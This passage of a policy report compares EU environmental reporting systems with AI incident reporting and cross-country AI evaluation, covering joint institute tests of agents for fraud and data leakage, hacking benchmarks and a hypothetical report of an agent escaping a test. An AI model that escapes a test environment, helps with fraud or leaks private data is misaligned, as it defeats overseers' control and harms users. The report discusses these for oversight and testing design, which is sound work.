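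The EEA's founding regulation gives it 15 tasks, listed in the European Commission's 2018 evaluation, but deciding whether a country has broken the law is not one of them. That is the Commission's job, and it can open infringement proceedings, which may end in the Court of Justice.

The European Commission has rarely opened infringement proceedings over reporting. In its 2017 fitness check, the Commission counted 92 cases since 2010 that concerned countries' failure to meet their reporting duties. These were either infringement proceedings or "EU pilots", informal exchanges with a government that can precede formal proceedings. Countries had sent around 6,300 regular reports, of which about 1.4% led to a pilot and 0.16%, or roughly ten, led to infringement proceedings.

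A low rate could mean that countries reported well or that the Commission overlooked poor reports. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because in a sample of 30 laws, Commission staff thought that around a third of countries' reporting had quality problems. Taking a government to court over an incomplete file is also slow, and the Commission may need the officials who compiled it to help fix the next one.

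Separating the two jobs could make countries more candid, because a reporter who suspects an instrument is faulty can ask the EEA for advice without alerting the body that brings cases. But nobody seems to have tested whether the separation changes what countries report, and there is no similar network without it to compare Eionet with.

The separation also gives the figures little protection, because the Commission can read them as soon as they arrive. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that Bulgaria had broken the EU's limits on airborne particles, based on figures from Bulgaria's own annual reports. The law required Bulgaria to report these figures even though they could be used against it, and its monitoring stations recorded the pollution whether or not that suited the government. These conditions probably matter more for honest reporting than which body receives the figures.

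Companies have a legal duty to report AI incidents, at least for the most powerful models, but AI reporting has little that works like an environmental monitoring station. Companies mostly describe incidents in their own words, using logs that nobody else sees. A company that is unsure whether an event counts as a serious incident may be reluctant to ask the AI Office, which can fine it. A separate helpdesk that did not share questions with enforcement staff would make it easier to ask, but it would not verify what companies report.

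### Publication and confidentiality

Under a 2003 EU directive, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority should normally answer within a month. It can refuse some requests, for example to protect trade secrets. But it cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information about emissions into the environment, such as what comes out of a factory's chimney.

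The EEA publishes most of the data it collects, so people usually do not have to request it. Its bathing water report is in especially high demand. Publication is less consistent for the many reports that the EEA doesn't handle. Of the 181 reporting obligations that the Commission counted, only 68 carried a specific legal duty to inform the public, although authorities also published information reported under others. In the Commission's public consultation, 79% of respondents rated making reported information fully available, subject to confidentiality, at least eight out of ten.

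Publication can also be slow. In the worst cases, the Commission published its findings three and a half years after the deadline for countries' reports, partly because countries sent their reports late. The Commission's three-yearly report on waste shipments contained outdated information. A similar delay would be worse for AI, because companies might have replaced the model several times before the findings appeared.

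The Commission publicly compared countries on household waste, grading each on 18 criteria with green, orange and red flags. It then wrote a diagnosis and recommendations for the ten countries with the lowest grades and discussed them with the national authorities. This approach needs less information than a full report on every rule, and it directs help to the countries that need it most. But the Commission acknowledged that the flags often could not show whether a country had broken a particular rule, so it would have to ask for more information before taking legal action.

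AI authorities could compare companies in the same way, starting with how long each takes to discover an incident and then to report it. Publishing the comparison would give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely. It would work only if companies had to report, because otherwise those that disclosed nothing would not appear in the comparison.

For now, the AI Act favours confidentiality. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and information that affects public security. They can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that protect it. The Act does not require anyone to publish the incident reports. People can request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

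A rule like the one for emissions would help. It would let a company keep its model's design and training data secret but make public the date and country of each serious incident, the kind of harm, the number of people affected and the system involved. An authority would still have to remove personal details, and it might delay publication while other companies fixed the same security flaw.

The Act requires a public register of most high-risk systems, and legislators have argued over how much it should contain. Under Article 49(2), providers must also register systems that appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses but that they judge to be harmless. The Commission proposed to delete this duty, and more than 50 organisations and experts signed a letter opposing the change, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. The Parliament and the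 Council, which adopt the law, both restored the duty in their own versions, as Amnesty International's *Open Letter* notes.

This register matters for incident reporting because a provider that judges its own system harmless has no duty to report the system's failures. If the system is in the register, a journalist or regulator can at least find it and question the provider's judgement, which they might otherwise not know about.

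### Protected reports and reports that lead to penalties

Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of incident reporting. One is learning, so that engineers and regulators can prevent the next failure, and the other is accountability, which means making those responsible correct the harm or pay a penalty. They found that few reporting systems serve both, because the two often need opposite designs. For example, people are less likely to volunteer a report to a regulator that might fine them for what it contains.

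The argument for protected reporting is that it could produce more detailed reports. A company that expects a fine may have its lawyers describe the failure in as few words as possible, and an engineer who notices a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone may prefer to fix it quietly. If neither had to fear a penalty, they might explain the cause, and other companies could then check their own systems for it. Aviation has long relied on protected reporting.

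On the other side, a company often knows things that nobody else can check, and saying nothing may be its best option unless silence is penalised. People who have suffered harm may also want compensation, which they cannot claim if the report stays secret. The wiki incident supports this side of the argument. The Code of Practice apparently set no deadline for OpenAI to report it, but OpenAI kept quiet during a period of bad publicity. A promise not to fine the company would not have removed its fear of more bad publicity.

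*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes that the United States combine three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm they had experienced or seen. Common minimum requirements would keep the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures. Companies would have to design their systems so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

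Wei and Heim draw their evidence partly from American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and states collected data that nobody could combine. They also cite places where mandatory reporting coincided with more reports and fewer harmful events. This does not prove that mandatory reporting caused the improvement, since hospitals that already cared about safety may have been more willing to accept it. The evidence for collecting reports from the public is more direct. In an emergency room study they describe, healthcare staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers identified others.

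The EU already has some of these parts. Besides requiring reports, the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. When national authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported its own breach, which gives companies a small incentive to be open. But the EU has no independent agency to investigate AI incidents and no protected channel for reporting near misses.

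Environmental reporting gives some support for treating a failure to report separately from the problem that should have been reported. Countries can face one legal case for failing to submit air quality data and another for exceeding pollution limits. The AI rules could make the same distinction by penalising concealment heavily and reducing fines for prompt reports. A body without enforcement powers could then run the protected channel, while the AI Office would still receive the compulsory reports.

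Protection should apply only to reports of events that have not harmed anyone. In the earlier example of the hiring program, an engineer who spotted the faulty model update before anyone used it could send a protected report. Once the program had rejected 640 people, the firm would have to report the incident to the Spanish authority, which could fine it. If protection covered both events, the firm could avoid the fine by reporting the rejections through the protected channel. The firm should also lose protection if it leaves a known fault in place and the fault later causes harm.

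## Making test results from different countries comparable

Two careful teams can test the same AI model and get different scores. The score depends partly on how the testers word the tasks, how many tries they allow and how they mark the answers. If one country reports that a model solved 50% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 65%, a regulator cannot tell from those figures whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

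Environmental agencies have dealt with this problem in two ways. Air quality laboratories measure the same gas and compare their readings. Water authorities keep their own methods, but agree on where "good" begins on each country's scale.

### Measuring the same gas

The European Commission's air pollution laboratory at Ispra in Italy, known as ERLAP, has run comparison exercises since the early 1990s, as Borowiak, Lagler and colleagues describe. National reference laboratories, which oversee the quality of measurements in their own countries, have to take part. More than 45 laboratories and institutes from 35 countries took part over 15 years.

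ERLAP prepares gas mixtures, and the laboratories measure them at the same time with their own instruments. Each laboratory reports a value and a margin of uncertainty. The organisers then check each value's deviation from the reference value against two criteria.

Suppose the mixture contains 100 units of nitrogen dioxide and a laboratory reports 104, plus or minus 3. If the organisers consider a spread of 2.5 units acceptable, the deviation of 4 gives a score of 1.6. Scores up to 2 are satisfactory, and scores of 3 or more are not, so the laboratory passes. But it understated its uncertainty, because the deviation of 4 is larger than the combined margin of about 3.2, which includes the organisers' own uncertainty of 1.

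The exercises take only a few days. *European Commission harmonisation programme for air quality measurements* reports that eight laboratories, including ERLAP, met from 20 to 23 May 2019 to measure five gases. Two did not report sulphur dioxide values. The final report was ready five months later. Eleven laboratories came to Ispra in March 2024, according to *Proficiency Testing Scheme, Measurements of Inorganic Gaseous Pollutants*.

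Some countries repeat the exercise at home. In October 2025 Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency, tested 19 organisations in Vienna and scored them with the European protocol. The people who run local stations are therefore scored by the same rules that the laboratory in Ispra uses. The test checks only how well they measure, not where their stations are.

### Aligning the grades for rivers and lakes

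Water authorities could not use the same method, because they judge a river's ecological health partly by the plants, insects and fish that live in it. Each country had its own way of sampling and scoring them, often with many years of records, and switching to a single European method would have made those records much less useful.

The Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, therefore let countries keep their methods. It sorts waters into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Countries had to get their waters to at least "good" by 2015, or by 2027 at the latest. The line between good and moderate matters most because it determines whether a country has to clean up a river. A government with a lenient method could rate its rivers "good" and meet the target without cleaning them up.

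To make countries' results comparable, the EU Water Framework Directive requires an exercise called intercalibration. Countries with similar waters form a regional group and choose what to compare, such as the effect of pollution on insects and other invertebrates in small lowland rivers. Each country expresses its scores as a ratio, where 1 means close to natural conditions and 0 means very badly damaged. The group then works out where each country's line between good and moderate condition falls on a common scale. A country whose line is clearly too lenient has to raise it.

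The agreed lines between classes can still fall at different scores in different countries. For river invertebrates, the line between good and moderate is 0.60 on Germany's scale and 0.75 on Ireland's, because the two methods count different things. A score of 0.70 therefore means good status in Germany and moderate status in Ireland. Comparing the raw scores would give the wrong answer, but the classes are meant to be comparable.

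This took far longer than the gas measurements. A working group began writing guidance in June 2001, and by 2007 the European Commission had received results for some groups of organisms. The Commission published the first agreed lines in 2008, so that countries could use them in their first river basin plans, but acknowledged that comparability was "not fully ensured" in some cases. It adopted its latest decision in February 2024, after four phases of work and nine years after the original deadline for good status.

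Many countries did not join a group or did not finish comparing their methods. The *Water Framework Directive Intercalibration Manual* sets out how they can fit a new or changed method to the completed results without repeating the exercise. They must show that the method meets the directive's definitions and that their class boundaries match those the group agreed on. A similar procedure would help an AI institute that joined a set of comparisons late.

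### Three institutes, one model

The AI institutes began with an exercise similar to the gas comparison. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used an open model and public tests because they wanted to compare their methods, not learn anything new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

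One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's team measured 89.9% correct answers, the UK's 94.8% and the US team 96.4%. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

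On a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The US team had told the model to reason before answering and had spent more time refining its instructions, while the others gave basic instructions. There was no error to correct. The US score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the lower scores are probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

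The pilot showed that institutes could explain why their results differed if they shared enough detail. But this required weekly meetings, even for one openly available model and a few easy tests. A national authority that received only the three scores could not have worked out why they differed.

### Testing across languages and settings

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

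A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. It involved the same nine participants, though not the US, and had two parts.

In one part, the institutes checked whether two agents would help with fraud or leak private information. They ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. An agent passed if, for example, it refused a harmful request or completed a harmless one safely. The better agent passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%.

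The results by language are less certain. The institutes ran each task once per model and language, and a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Canada's team also found that both agents often failed to use the Farsi versions of the tools. An agent that tries to commit fraud but cannot work the software may look safer than one that succeeds, and the team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

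Marking was also a problem. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human markers then checked it. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. If two countries used different judges, part of any difference in their scores would come from the marking.

In the other part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. They ran every puzzle ten times and then changed one setting at a time:

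- **Randomness:** When the testers raised the setting that makes answers more varied (called temperature) from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. The other model hardly changed.
- **Attempts:** One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some tries and failed them on others. For the other model the figure was 39.
- **Length limit:** Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference to their scores.
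- **Tools:** When the testers removed a tool, the models usually found a way round it, but used far more computing power.

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. One puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

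Temperature affected one model but not the other, so testers need to keep recording a setting even if it made no difference in an earlier test. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary, naming the wrong one as sensitive to temperature.

### The latest comparison: Singapore and Korea

The most recent published comparison involved only the Singapore and South Korean institutes, which finished the work in January 2026 and published a fuller account in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 realistic office tasks the institutes wrote, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Each task exposed the agent to private information. In one, the agent had to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own side was considering suing.

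Both institutes tested the same three models on all 12 tasks, ten times each, and used the same AI judge and marking criteria. But each built its own testing software. Singapore used imitation versions of some tools, while Korea connected to some live services. Singapore's agents talked to a simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last.

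The table shows how often each model did a task entirely correctly and safely.

| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Model B's gap of more than 23 points on Singapore's tasks is hard to explain by luck. It comes almost entirely from how well the model did the work. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but it did the whole task correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and 21 of Korea's. The institutes changed several things at once, so nobody can say which one caused the difference.

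The smaller gaps on Korea's tasks arose because Singapore's software stopped 17 runs that went over its limit, and the institutes left these runs out of the percentages. If they had counted them as failures, Singapore's figures would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two points of Korea's.

The safety checks also differed. If an agent never sends an email, the judge cannot check whether the email leaks anything, so it marks the check "not applicable". On Singapore's tasks, the judge did this for 37 of Model A's 290 checks in Korea, but only six in Singapore. Model A passed 88% of the remaining checks in Korea and 85% in Singapore. It may have looked slightly safer in Korea partly because it completed less of the work.

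Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on each set of tasks, even where their scores differed widely. The water authorities aimed for this kind of agreement. Two institutes could run their own tests on the same few models, see where each model falls on both scales, and agree on a line between, say, "moderate" and "high" risk. The matching order is weak evidence that this would work, because there were only three models and A and C were so close on Korea's tasks. But this approach would cost much less than making every institute use the same software.

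### What an evaluation record needs

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who use existing tests and let software mark the answers. It says testers should always mark answers the same way when they compare models, but need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

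Testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of questions and report the score from another. Otherwise they are choosing the prompt that happens to suit the scored questions. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the reported result.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that testers should explain the purpose of the test and disclose their links to the company. These recommendations and the problems found in the joint tests suggest the following record.

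| Field | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the company running it | Two providers may run the same model with different abilities |
| Access | Public or special access, and whether safeguards were on | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits | One model's score fell by 39% at a higher temperature |
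| Tools and scaffolding | The tools and the software that lets the model use them | Model B scored 58% in Singapore and 35% in Korea |
| Prompts | Full instructions and any examples | Scores on one reading test ranged from 73 to 83 |
| Attempts | Number of tries per task | About half the Intercode puzzles had mixed results |
| Scoring rule | How tries are combined, who marks them and which runs are left out | Unfinished runs can raise or lower the score |
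| Test | Name, version and known faults | A wrong file name looks like a failed hack |
| Uncertainty | A range, and how the testers calculated it | A small difference looks like progress |
| Tester | Any payment from or ties to the developer | Readers cannot judge possible bias |

In ISED's example for the uncertainty field, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the testers asked another 100 similar questions, its score would probably fall between 74% and 89%, so a different model that scored 87% might be no better.

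The record would be most useful with a log of every attempt attached. The network wants testers to keep these logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the judge's reasoning. The logs would be easier to exchange if testers used the same software. The pilot used two platforms, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore.

Small institutes may struggle to do all of this, and the network does not say what a team with little money should do first. In the hacking tests, the uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a small institute could probably run five attempts instead of ten.

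The guidance also doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards, or how models tend to behave. These include the tests regulators most need after the hacking incidents of 2026. After the network's meeting in Seoul in July, its members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### One model, two scores

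Suppose the French and Japanese institutes test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. Their records match except for the scoring rule.

| Field | French institute | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | K3.1 | K3.1 |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Tools | Command line and Python | Command line and Python |
| Prompt | Version 4 | Version 4 |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 3 |
| Scoring rule | Average of all attempts | Solved if any attempt succeeds |
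| Score | 50% | 65% |

The model solves 30 of the tasks every time, never solves 30 others, and solves the remaining 40 on about half its tries.

France averages the attempts. The model gets full marks on 30 tasks and half marks on 40, for a score of 50%. Japan counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in three tries. On each of the 40 uncertain tasks, the chance of failing all three tries is one in eight, so the model solves about 35 of them. Adding the 30 easy tasks brings the score to 65%.

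If both governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 60%, only Japan would restrict this one. Both scores are correct, but Japan's is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and France's to a security company that needs the model to work the first time. With ten attempts, Japan's score would rise to about 70%, while France's would stay at about 50%.

A confidence interval would not reveal that the two countries used different scoring rules, because it reflects only chance in which questions were chosen. Even if France knew Japan's rule, it couldn't convert Japan's 65% into its own figure, because the conversion depends on how many tasks the model solves only some of the time. But if Japan shared a list of all 300 attempts, marked pass or fail, France could calculate its own score in a few minutes. Japan could share that list without revealing the tasks.

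### What companies and institutes share

Companies publish test scores for new models in reports often called system cards. Each company chooses its own tests, settings and level of detail, so two companies' scores on the same test may not be comparable.

The pre-release reports that the AI Office receives under the Code of Practice are fuller than what the public sees, which may be only a summary. Companies must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The Office could therefore build the best collection of comparable results in Europe, but only if it asks every company for the same fields.

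The OECD publishes companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire based on the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. The first answers came out in April 2025. They describe in words how companies test their models and manage risks. A national authority can use them to see whether a company has a testing programme, but not to compare models.

Governments have made some separate arrangements. The UK and US institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Taking part is voluntary, so the results may leave out the companies that most worry a foreign regulator.

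Outside testers are also asking for more openness. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published after the heads of several AI companies called for independent testers to work inside their firms. The signatories want testers to keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and level of access. They also want companies to let several organisations test each model and explain where their conclusions differ. This would help comparison because a disagreement between two testers can reveal a setting that neither thought to report.

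### What they withhold

Security is the strongest reason to hold back some results. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain correct answers about how to make one. ISED recommends that testers describe how they built and checked such a test without releasing the questions, and perhaps publish some invented examples. Testers who find a way around a model's safeguards should tell the developer and trusted government bodies, but not publish the method.

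Publishing the questions can also spoil a test. If they end up in the next model's training data, that model may memorize the answers, making its score a poor measure of its ability. ISED thinks testers need to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar training material. The air quality laboratories don't have this problem, since instruments can't be trained on the correct readings in advance.

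Secret questions are also hard to protect from the company being tested, because testers usually send them to a closed model through the company's servers. An institute that wants to reuse a test needs either the company's promise not to store the questions or a way to run the model on machines the company does not control.

Commercial secrecy affects the fields themselves, because a company may not want rivals to see its hidden instructions, the design of its safeguards or a weakness it has not fixed. Even the institutes' joint reports often leave out the model's name. The 2024 pilot identified Llama, but the 2025 tests and the Singapore–Korea tests called the models A, B and so on. Leaving out the names did little harm to studies whose main aim was to improve testing methods. But a third country could not use the results to decide whether to allow a particular model, because it would not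 know which one they described.

ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the developer. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that institutes keep reviewing what they share with the network, because the reasons for and against sharing change over time. For example, an attack may become safe to publish once the developer has blocked it.

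Most fields in the record could be public under such an arrangement, because the model version, settings, number of attempts, scoring rule and range around the score rarely help an attacker. Institutes could exchange the logs and full prompts under a confidentiality agreement and keep the questions sealed. An institute that doubted another's result could ask the other to rerun a sample with a different setting and send back only the scores.

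## Where the comparison between environmental and AI reporting fails

Most environmental data come from governments measuring the air, water or wildlife on their own territory year after year, whereas an AI incident report starts with a company admitting that its product went wrong, perhaps only once, in a country where the company may have no office. Six objections to the comparison follow from this difference.

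Two parts of environmental reporting look much more like AI reporting, though, and make a fairer test of the comparison. The EU's database of industrial accidents records sudden events, and its register of factory emissions relies on companies' own reports.

### The database of industrial accidents

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over neighbouring towns. The accident gave its name to the Seveso directives, the EU's rules for sites that hold dangerous substances. The first directive, from 1982, required governments to tell the European Commission about major accidents. The current one, from 2012, covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about a third in Germany, according to the Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

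National authorities report accidents to a shared database called eMARS. Reporting is compulsory if the accident passes a threshold, such as EUR 2 million of damage on the site. Authorities can also add near misses that might teach other sites something, and countries outside the EU can contribute voluntarily. Anyone can read the published reports, but they leave out the company's name and the location. The European Commission explains on the database's website that a "blame culture" would make people much less willing to share what happened.

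The Commission's research centre ran the incident database until the end of 2025. The European Environment Agency, which is at the centre of Eionet, took it over in January 2026. The agency asks each country to confirm that its old reports arrived intact before sending new ones.

The MARS database is small. CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS* gives 178 accidents for the first decade. EU Monitor's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) gives 490 for 2000 to 2014, of which 421 were major. The number of major accidents held fairly steady over those years while the number of sites grew. This is mild evidence that sites became safer, but countries that had just joined the EU may also have reported less.

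By the time of its review, the Commission had published 87 reports for 2019 to 2022, covering 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event. It concluded that major accidents had fallen to 22 a year. That figure seems to count all 87 reports, because the 62 major accidents average between 15 and 16 a year. The data are also incomplete. They show 24 major accidents in 2021 and only six in 2022, probably because some investigations had not finished. The review gives 40 deaths for the four years in its text but 24 in a chart, without explaining the difference.

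The database is therefore more useful for describing accidents than for counting them. The Commission has organised workshops on fireworks, explosives and ammonium nitrate after major accidents involving them, and a good description of what went wrong is more useful in a workshop than an exact total.

### Emission reports from factories

Under a 2006 EU regulation, operators of large industrial sites report each year how much of certain pollutants they release and how much waste they send elsewhere. According to slides from TFEIP, an international task force on emission inventories, operators send their data to the national authority, which checks them. The country then compiles one file for all its sites, and the EEA checks the data again and publishes them. Unlike the accident database, the public portal names the sites.

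*Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024) replaces these rules, starting with the data for 2027. Operators must measure their emissions if practicable, otherwise calculate them, and estimate only as a last resort. They will also report their operating hours and production volume, so that readers can tell whether a factory became cleaner or just made fewer goods. Governments may do the calculations for fish farms and livestock farms, which might lack the resources. Countries must deliver the data within 11 months of the end of the year.

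The EEA uses the reports to estimate what industrial air pollution costs society in illness and environmental damage. *The costs to health and the environment from industrial air pollution* (EEA, 2024) covers more than 10,000 sites and finds that these costs fell by nearly 35% between 2012 and 2021. They were still between EUR 268 billion and EUR 428 billion in 2021, and about 1% of the sites caused half of the damage, according to Agence Europe's *Costs to EU of air pollution from large industrial installations remain considerable*. The EEA's *Counting the costs of industrial pollution* found a similar concentration in 2017, when 211 of 11,655 sites caused half of the damage, so a government with few inspectors could start with those sites.

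It is much harder to say that the reports made industry cleaner. The energy sector accounted for 72% of the fall, according to the European Environment Agency's *External cost of industrial air emissions*, but power companies also faced stricter limits and closed coal plants in the same period. The register did show where the change happened, which national totals could not.

Naming companies also makes mistakes more serious. The European Environment Agency's *Estimating the external costs of industrial air pollution* (2024) records that in April 2024, three months after publishing the estimates, the agency corrected the figures for one site and the site ranking based on them. An AI register that ranked companies would need an equally public way to correct errors.

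### AI companies hold the facts

A government can put an air quality monitor beside a road without asking anyone, but a few companies hold most of the records of what AI systems do. By this argument, AI regulators can learn little from a network of national bodies that each report on their own territory.

The factory register weakens the objection, since its data also come from companies. Authorities collect the figures from thousands of operators, many of which would rather not publish them, and the data are still good enough to show which sites do the most damage. National bodies still have plenty to do in such a system, because they receive and question the reports and follow up on missing ones.

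The objection is stronger for checking the reports. A factory has a fixed location that inspectors can visit. Between 2019 and 2022, national authorities inspected on average 65% of the larger Seveso sites at least once a year. Nine countries shut down 67 sites in total because their safety measures were seriously deficient. An AI company's logs may be stored on servers on another continent, and no authority has a routine programme for inspecting them. A regulator that copied the factory register without the inspections would mostly have to rely on what companies chose to report.

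### Nobody counts how much AI people use

An air quality station measures pollution every hour, so a year has a known number of readings. AI incidents are separate events, and a count of them means little without a figure for total use. If one company reports 12 incidents in 300 million agent tasks and another reports six in 30 million, the second company has half as many incidents but five times the rate.

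Governments know how many Seveso sites there are, so the accident database allows an estimate of the accident rate. The 62 major accidents of 2019 to 2022 come to about 1.4 a year for every 1,000 sites. This rate counts a fuel depot the same as a large refinery, and the unfinished reports make it look lower than it was, but it can be roughly compared with earlier periods.

AI has no agreed unit of activity. Regulators could count users, conversations, tasks or hours of running time, and each would favour a different kind of company. One firm's "task" may be a two-minute search and another's a two-day programming job. The factory register asks about operating hours and production volume, and AI regulators could begin in a similar way, by requiring companies to report a measure of activity along with the harm. For agents, hours of running time might be the least bad choice, since companies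 already track computing use for billing. For chatbots, the number of conversations would make more sense.

An AI incident database can list what happened, but it cannot yet show whether one company's products are safer than another's.

### Models change faster than pollutants

Scientists can compare nitrogen dioxide readings taken 30 years apart because the gas has not changed, but reports on AI models are harder to compare over time because a company may replace a model within months or change it without changing its name.

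Lists of pollutants do change, but slowly. The 2024 regulation lets the Commission add substances to the factory register without a new law. It also required the Commission to review the list by the end of 2025, including the thresholds for PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. However, the Commission's evaluation of the old register dates from 2017, and the first data under the new rules are expected in 2028, according to the European Commission's *Industrial Emissions Portal Regulation (IEPR)*. If AI regulators took 11 years to update a reporting form, many of the products it described would be obsolete.

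The accident reports suggest which information would stay useful. If a report explains that workers switched off an alarm because it kept ringing for no reason, other plants can learn from that long after the company has demolished the original one. Similarly, the manager in the earlier example who switched off the staff review of rejections made a mistake that another manager could repeat with any hiring program. A report on which surnames a particular model version rejected would be urgent for a few months and then mainly of historical interest.

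The objection therefore rules out long-term statistics on individual models, but not on kinds of harm or the mistakes people make when using AI.

### Yearly reports come too late

Most environmental reports are made yearly or less often, but an AI fault can spread to 20 countries in a day. Eionet can move faster when information comes straight from an instrument, as with hourly air quality data, but AI incident reports need someone to find out what happened.

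The accident database is slower than the yearly reports. According to its website, a report takes about three years on average to go through investigation, internal review and translation, and longer if there is a court case. The Commission's 2025 review gives a shorter range of six months to two years. If reports took three years, the full account of a January 2027 AI incident would not be available across Europe until 2030, when the company might have replaced the model several times.

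Slow accident reports are tolerable for chemical plants because the database exists for learning, and firefighters and neighbours get their warnings by other routes. AI regulators need both a warning and an explanation, and the AI Act allows for both through short deadlines and follow-up reports. But the environmental record suggests that the follow-ups may be slow. Governments have had more than 40 years to speed up their accident reports, and legal review, translation and careful investigation still delay them.

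### Reports can help attackers

A description of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards could help a criminal, unlike a table of nitrate levels, because a reader might repeat the attack the same day.

Some environmental data raise a milder version of the problem. An account of how a chemical store exploded might interest a saboteur, and the EEA has set up a separate area in Reportnet 3.0 where countries can exchange files that may contain restricted data. The accident database mainly protects its data by hiding names and places, but it does this to encourage honest reporting. Hiding names would do little to protect AI reports, because an attacker needs the method, which may work on several companies' models.

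Anonymity would also be harder to keep in AI reporting, and environmental reporting offers no good solution to this problem. There are 11,059 Seveso sites, but only a few companies build the most powerful models. If a report described an agent escaping from a test, journalists would soon be guessing which company was responsible.

### The main developers are in the United States and China

EU law can oblige Poland to report on Polish rivers, and a factory in Poland must follow Polish and EU law, whoever owns it. But an AI company in California or Hangzhou can serve Polish customers without having any employees in Poland.

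The AI Act covers part of this gap because it applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. It doesn't apply to companies that stay out of the European market, and it gives the EU no clear right to be told about harm elsewhere, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

Countries outside the EU can report to the accident database voluntarily. The Commission's Joint Research Centre says on its website that the database is one of only five open databases of its kind in the world and covers the widest range of countries. Voluntary reports can spread lessons, but they cannot show how many accidents happened in a country that sends none. An international AI body, as proposed, would have the same limit unless countries agreed to binding duties to report.

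### Medicines, aviation and computer security

The table compares how medicine, aviation and computer security have dealt with the problems that environmental reporting leaves open. The medicine figures come from the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) and the aviation figures from the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). The computer security column describes NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

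| | Medicine side effects | Aviation | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Drug companies, national authorities and sponsors of clinical trials, partly from what doctors and patients tell them | Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers, airport and ground staff, usually through their employers | Organisations that suffer an incident, such as hospitals and energy companies |
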